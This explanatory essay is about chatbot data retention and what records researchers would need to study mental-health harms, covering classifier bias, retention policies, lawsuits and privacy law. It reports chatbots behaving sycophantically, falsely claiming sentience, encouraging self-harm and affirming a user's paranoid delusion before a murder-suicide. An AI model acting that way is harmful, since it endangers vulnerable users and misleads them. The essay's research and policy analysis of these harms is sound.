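| Time and length of each conversation | Comparing the hours before a crisis with earlier hours |
| Age band and country | Expected counts |
| When the account opened, fell silent and closed | Finding new users and detecting dropout |
| All of the above for a random sample of ordinary users | A baseline for every other comparison |

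A company should record which model wrote each reply, because ChatGPT can switch models in the middle of a conversation. It also needs to record the system prompt, because new instructions, like those OpenAI gave its sycophantic model in April 2025, can change how the same model behaves. Users' own copies of their chats often lack these details. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and could not tell which model nine of them had used.

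Companies would need to keep the memory a chatbot stores about each user, because it can lead the same model to give two people different replies to the same message. If an investigator reruns a dead user's last conversation without that memory, the model may reply differently than it did to the user.

Memory is also the only item in the table that may contain what a user wrote, so a company could keep the other items for years after deleting the conversations.

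### Why keeping only flagged conversations fails

Keeping only the conversations that a company's classifier flags as worrying would bias many of the comparisons. A company might still prefer to do this because it would save storage and protect most users' privacy.

In the invented study of 200 people in a suicidal crisis, 36 had a long chat just before the crisis but not a week earlier, and 12 had one a week earlier but not just before, which gives an odds ratio of 3. Another 40 had long chats both times. Suppose the classifier flagged three-quarters of the long chats just before a crisis but only a quarter of those a week earlier, when people were calmer. If the company kept only the flagged chats, its records would show about 50 people with a long chat just before the crisis but not a week earlier, and five or six with the reverse. The odds ratio would rise from 3 to 9 because the company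 had deleted more of the earlier chats.

Classifiers also miss people in danger, as OpenAI's apparently did in Adam Raine's last conversation. An archive of only flagged messages could therefore leave out some of the most important evidence.

A random sample of ordinary users would avoid both problems, and it would not always need to be large. With 10,000 users, researchers could estimate how common a pattern of use is to within about one percentage point. Studying deaths would require many more people but less detail about each. The company would have to choose the sample before anyone knew who had come to harm, and keep following people who stopped using the chatbot.

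### How a new classifier can create a false trend

When companies improve their classifiers, the number of flagged users can change even if the users haven't. Suppose 500 of every million users are suicidal in a given week. As in the earlier example, the old classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A new, stricter classifier catches 60% and wrongly flags only 0.02%.

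| Suicidal users per million | Flagged by the old classifier | Flagged by the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |

If the company changes classifiers while the number of suicidal users doubles, the number of flagged users falls from 1,400 to 800. If it also released a new chatbot model that month, it could sincerely announce that the model had nearly halved suicidal conversations.

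Recording the classifier's version would tell researchers when it changed. To compare counts from before and after the change, the company would also have to run both classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks and save both scores. Even then, no single conversion factor would work, because the new classifier flags 36% as many users as the old one in the first row and 44% as many in the second. People would need to read a random sample of conversations to learn how many suicidal users each classifier misses and how many others it flags by mistake.

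Such errors can be more common for some labels than for others. Moore and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to label messages, and two of the researchers read every message it labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled suicidal but only 82 of the 133 labelled violent. Checking only flagged messages can't show how many the model missed. Moore and colleagues note that people may use euphemisms for suicide, and recommend caution about any company's estimate of how many users are in crisis.

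### What donated chats can show

Researchers without access to companies' records have asked users to donate their chats. The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues contributed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation for people who say AI has harmed them. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

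In the logs, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. A company can use findings like these to improve its chatbot even if it doesn't know whether the replies affected what happened to users.

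Like the support group's survey, the study included no unharmed users, so it can't show whether any of this behaviour is more common among people who became delusional. Moore and colleagues also left out donated logs that showed no sign of delusions.

Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the romance may have kept people talking, or that people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to express affection. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in", delusional spirals. That is a fair reading of the transcripts, but the study had no diagnoses or health records to show what happened to people outside the chats.

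A larger collection would have the same limits. The Human Line Project had gathered almost 450 stories by June 2026, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often ordinary users seek similar help. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude are for things like emotional support, advice or companionship. Compared with that baseline, 5% could be higher than expected, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two figures cover different chatbots and define the conversations differently.

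### What companies keep now

The largest companies publish how long they keep chats. The table covers their consumer products and draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Chatbot | When chats are normally deleted | What the company may keep for longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Chats no longer tied to an account, and anything needed for security or legal reasons |
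| Claude | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Chats flagged for breaking the rules (2 years), their classifier scores (7 years), and de-identified chats from users who allow training (5 years) |
| Gemini | After 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | Chats that people have reviewed (3 years), and how often someone uses Gemini (until they delete their account) |

Private modes have shorter limits. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days, and Google normally keeps them for 72 hours. Character.AI sets no fixed period, according to Terms.Law, a website that grades privacy policies.

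These periods are often too short for studying harms that develop slowly. If a woman deletes her chats in March and becomes psychotic in June, OpenAI will normally have erased them by the end of April. The remaining chats also aren't a random sample, since people may delete chats because they are ashamed of them or because they have recovered.

Anthropic keeps classifier scores for a long time, but its current policy mentions only chats flagged for breaking its rules. Someone who tells Claude that they feel hopeless may not have broken any rules. In an older version, *How long do you store personal data?*, Anthropic promised to keep scores for seven years "for all products", without limiting this to flagged chats. If Anthropic now deletes the scores of ordinary chats sooner, it will be harder to establish a baseline.

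Google keeps usage frequency after deleting the chats, which is closer to what researchers need. But all three policies mainly cover users' data, and they don't show whether the companies keep old system prompts, rollout times and lists of test groups. Those records describe the companies' own products, so privacy is a weak reason for discarding them.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

In 2025, a court briefly forced OpenAI to keep far more data. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The order of 13 May, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws mandated it.

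The order covered free users, most individual subscribers and many developers, but not large business and university accounts. OpenAI appealed. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The judge, Ona Wang, issued the order ending that duty on 9 October, according to Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025). Logs already saved remained available for the case, and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

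OpenAI said it would store a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. That period includes the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the switch to GPT-5, two of the best natural experiments so far. A copyright dispute may therefore have preserved records that could help show whether the GPT-4o update harmed people. But OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the data, and only to meet legal obligations, so health researchers can't use it.

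In the same lawsuit, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI eventually had to provide 20 million, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI removed or masked personal details and restricted copying and printing. It called the demand an invasion of users' privacy. The handover shows that a company can prepare millions of chats for outsiders to inspect under supervision, but health researchers would also need a way to link the chats to what happened to the users.

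### Chats after a death

When a user dies, the company often has the fullest record of their last conversations, and it may also be the defendant. In the Raine case, OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal. Sealing them protects the teenager's privacy but prevents outsiders from checking whether the passages each side quotes are typical.

In another case, a victim's estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full chat history. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. He had posted hours of videos of his chats with ChatGPT, in which it affirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that none of the publicly available chats show him discussing killing her or himself. According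 to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, his mother's estate says the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement when it refused, and Ars Technica found that OpenAI had no clear policy on users' data after death.

The missing chats might show that ChatGPT encouraged the killing, that it urged Soelberg to get help, or that he never mentioned the killing. Their absence isn't evidence for any of these. Soelberg also chose which chats to publish, so the ones in his videos may not be typical of the rest.

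A fairer rule would require a company to preserve the whole account, including memory and model versions, as soon as it learns of a death that may be connected with its chatbot. An independent examiner could then decide which parts the family and the court need to see. This review would also protect people the dead person wrote about, who did not agree to have their information disclosed.

### Linking use to deaths and illness

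Even complete chat records can't show which users later went to hospital or died. An inactive account is poor evidence of a death, because so many people stop using a chatbot when they lose interest.

Researchers would need to link accounts to health records and death registers. They could do this without giving any one organisation all the data. The AI company and the registry would each replace names with codes, and a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, would match the codes that belonged to the same person.

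| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| AI company | Names and chatbot use, but no health outcomes |
| Death or health registry | Names and outcomes, but no chatbot use |
| Trusted third party | Names and both sets of codes, but no details of use or outcomes |
| Researchers | Use and outcomes under a code, but no names |

The registry would have to send the third party all its records for the chosen period. If it were given a list of chatbot users and sent only their records, it would learn who used the chatbot.

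Matching users to death records would be difficult, because many people sign up with a nickname or a false age. Suppose one version of a chatbot has 40 deaths among its users and another has 20, a ratio of 2. If the third party misses a quarter of the deaths in each group, it finds 30 and 15, and the ratio is still 2. If it then wrongly links 10 living users in each group to someone else's death, it counts 40 and 25, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Wrong matches can hide harm, so the third party should accept only close matches, even though it would miss more deaths.

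Consent is also difficult, because researchers can't ask people who have died. A company could invite a random sample of users to join a study when they open their accounts, and ask for an official health number to make matching easier. Some of the people at greatest risk would probably refuse. In a randomised test, the company should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a version, so that the version can't affect who agrees.

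A law could instead allow linkage without individual consent if an ethics committee approved it. The American suicide prevention trial did something similar with patients in usual care. People may find this harder to accept from an AI company than from their own health system.

Some studies can use totals without linking individual users' records. A company could publish weekly totals of users and hours by age band, region and model version, and researchers could compare them with hospital statistics. The proposed comparison of 17- and 18-year-olds on Character.AI could use totals like these. The totals expose very little about anyone if the company leaves out very small groups, but studies based on them would miss harm to a small share of users.

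### The case against keeping more

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. The 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT might not have done so if she had expected a stranger to read them. Stored conversations can leak, and police, employers or an abusive partner may try to obtain them. Research on harm would focus on the most sensitive conversations.

A promise to use records only for health research may not bind a future court or government, or a company that buys the service. In the New York Times copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had chosen to delete, even though those users had no part in the dispute. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI confronts user panic over court-ordered retention of ChatGPT logs*, described the users' reaction as panic.

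Keeping records could also do harm by discouraging people from confiding in chatbots. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, roughly 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. If a new retention rule led 5% of them to hide those thoughts from ChatGPT, that would be about 60,000 people a week. Some might tell a friend instead, which could be better for them. Others would tell nobody, and ChatGPT would have no reason to suggest a crisis line. The records would also show fewer signs of crisis, which would distort the research.

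Willison reports that Sam Altman has argued that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The comparison supports confidentiality, but doctors also keep notes for years, and the Danish and Vanderbilt studies depended on those notes. Patients accept this partly because strict rules govern who can read them. Chatbot users have less protection, so it would be reasonable to demand similar rules before the research begins.

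ChatGPT already saves ordinary chats until the user deletes them. For many users, research would therefore give new people access to their chats and link those chats to health records, but it wouldn't require storing them longer. The strongest objection is to keeping the text of deleted chats, which most of the records in the first table don't require.

### Getting the evidence with less text

A company could delete the text of conversations on its usual schedule and keep data derived from it, such as each conversation's length, its classifier scores and whether the chatbot showed a referral. It could store this data under a code for several years, and the third party could keep the key that links codes to names.

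A serious drawback of derived features is that someone has to choose them in advance. Moore and colleagues started with 53 labels and reduced them to 28 after several rounds of reading and testing. A company that saved only a suicide score in 2024 could not later count how often its chatbot had claimed to be conscious. It could reduce this problem by keeping the full text from a small random sample of consenting users and running new classifiers on that text.

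Replacing users' names with codes doesn't make their chats anonymous. If a teacher names her village and mentions her twin's recent death, anyone who knows her could identify her. So researchers should read chats only inside a secure system that doesn't let them copy text out, and staff should check their results before release. This makes research slower and more expensive, and smaller teams may need public funding to take part.

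A company could also test whether its study makes people more guarded by inviting a random half of a group of new users to join, then comparing how often each half mentioned suicide. The invited half would include people who declined. If that half mentioned suicide clearly less often, the company would have direct evidence of the harm that privacy advocates fear.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. The law defines these chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs. Companies must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

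A count of referrals is weak evidence about harm. If a company reports 20,000 one year and 40,000 the next, it may have gained users or made its trigger more sensitive, or the same people may have seen the notice more often. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but companies don't have to report the results. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to submit to independent audits. The final law dropped all three requirements. Those counts would also have been hard to interpret without the number of users and the classifier's version.

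It is also unclear which chatbots the law covers. Another California Legislature analysis contrasts companions such as Replika with "general-use models such as ChatGPT", but the law's broad definition might also cover ChatGPT. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says companies will need logs to count referrals accurately. If companies also recorded the time and the model version, researchers could use the same logs to help test whether referrals work.

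The law already requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on the study of donated chats, supported a similar law in Washington State. He told Mills Rodrigo that the law would be a chance to learn whether such measures work, but that he wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies". In their 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, along with borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These cases would help show why some people recover, but researchers would still need data on ordinary users for a baseline.

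The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger right of access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

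Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers can apply to the company for publicly accessible data or go through a vetting process for other data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The vetting route matters more here because chats are private. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) says vetted researchers can request moderation records and exposure logs, which record what a service showed its users. For ChatGPT, comparable records might include model versions, referrals and classifier scores.

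The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the Act include serious harm to mental well-being. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, researchers must be independent of commercial interests but can work anywhere, so an American team could ask for data about users in Germany. The duties don't yet apply, so nobody knows whether OpenAI or regulators will accept requests about private emotional conversations on a service that the Commission treats as a search engine. Article 40 doesn't cover companion apps that the Commission hasn't designated.

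Researchers with a right of access also can't get records that a company never made. If a vetted researcher asks in 2027 which system prompt a user's chatbot had on a particular night in April 2025, OpenAI can answer only if it saved that information at the time.
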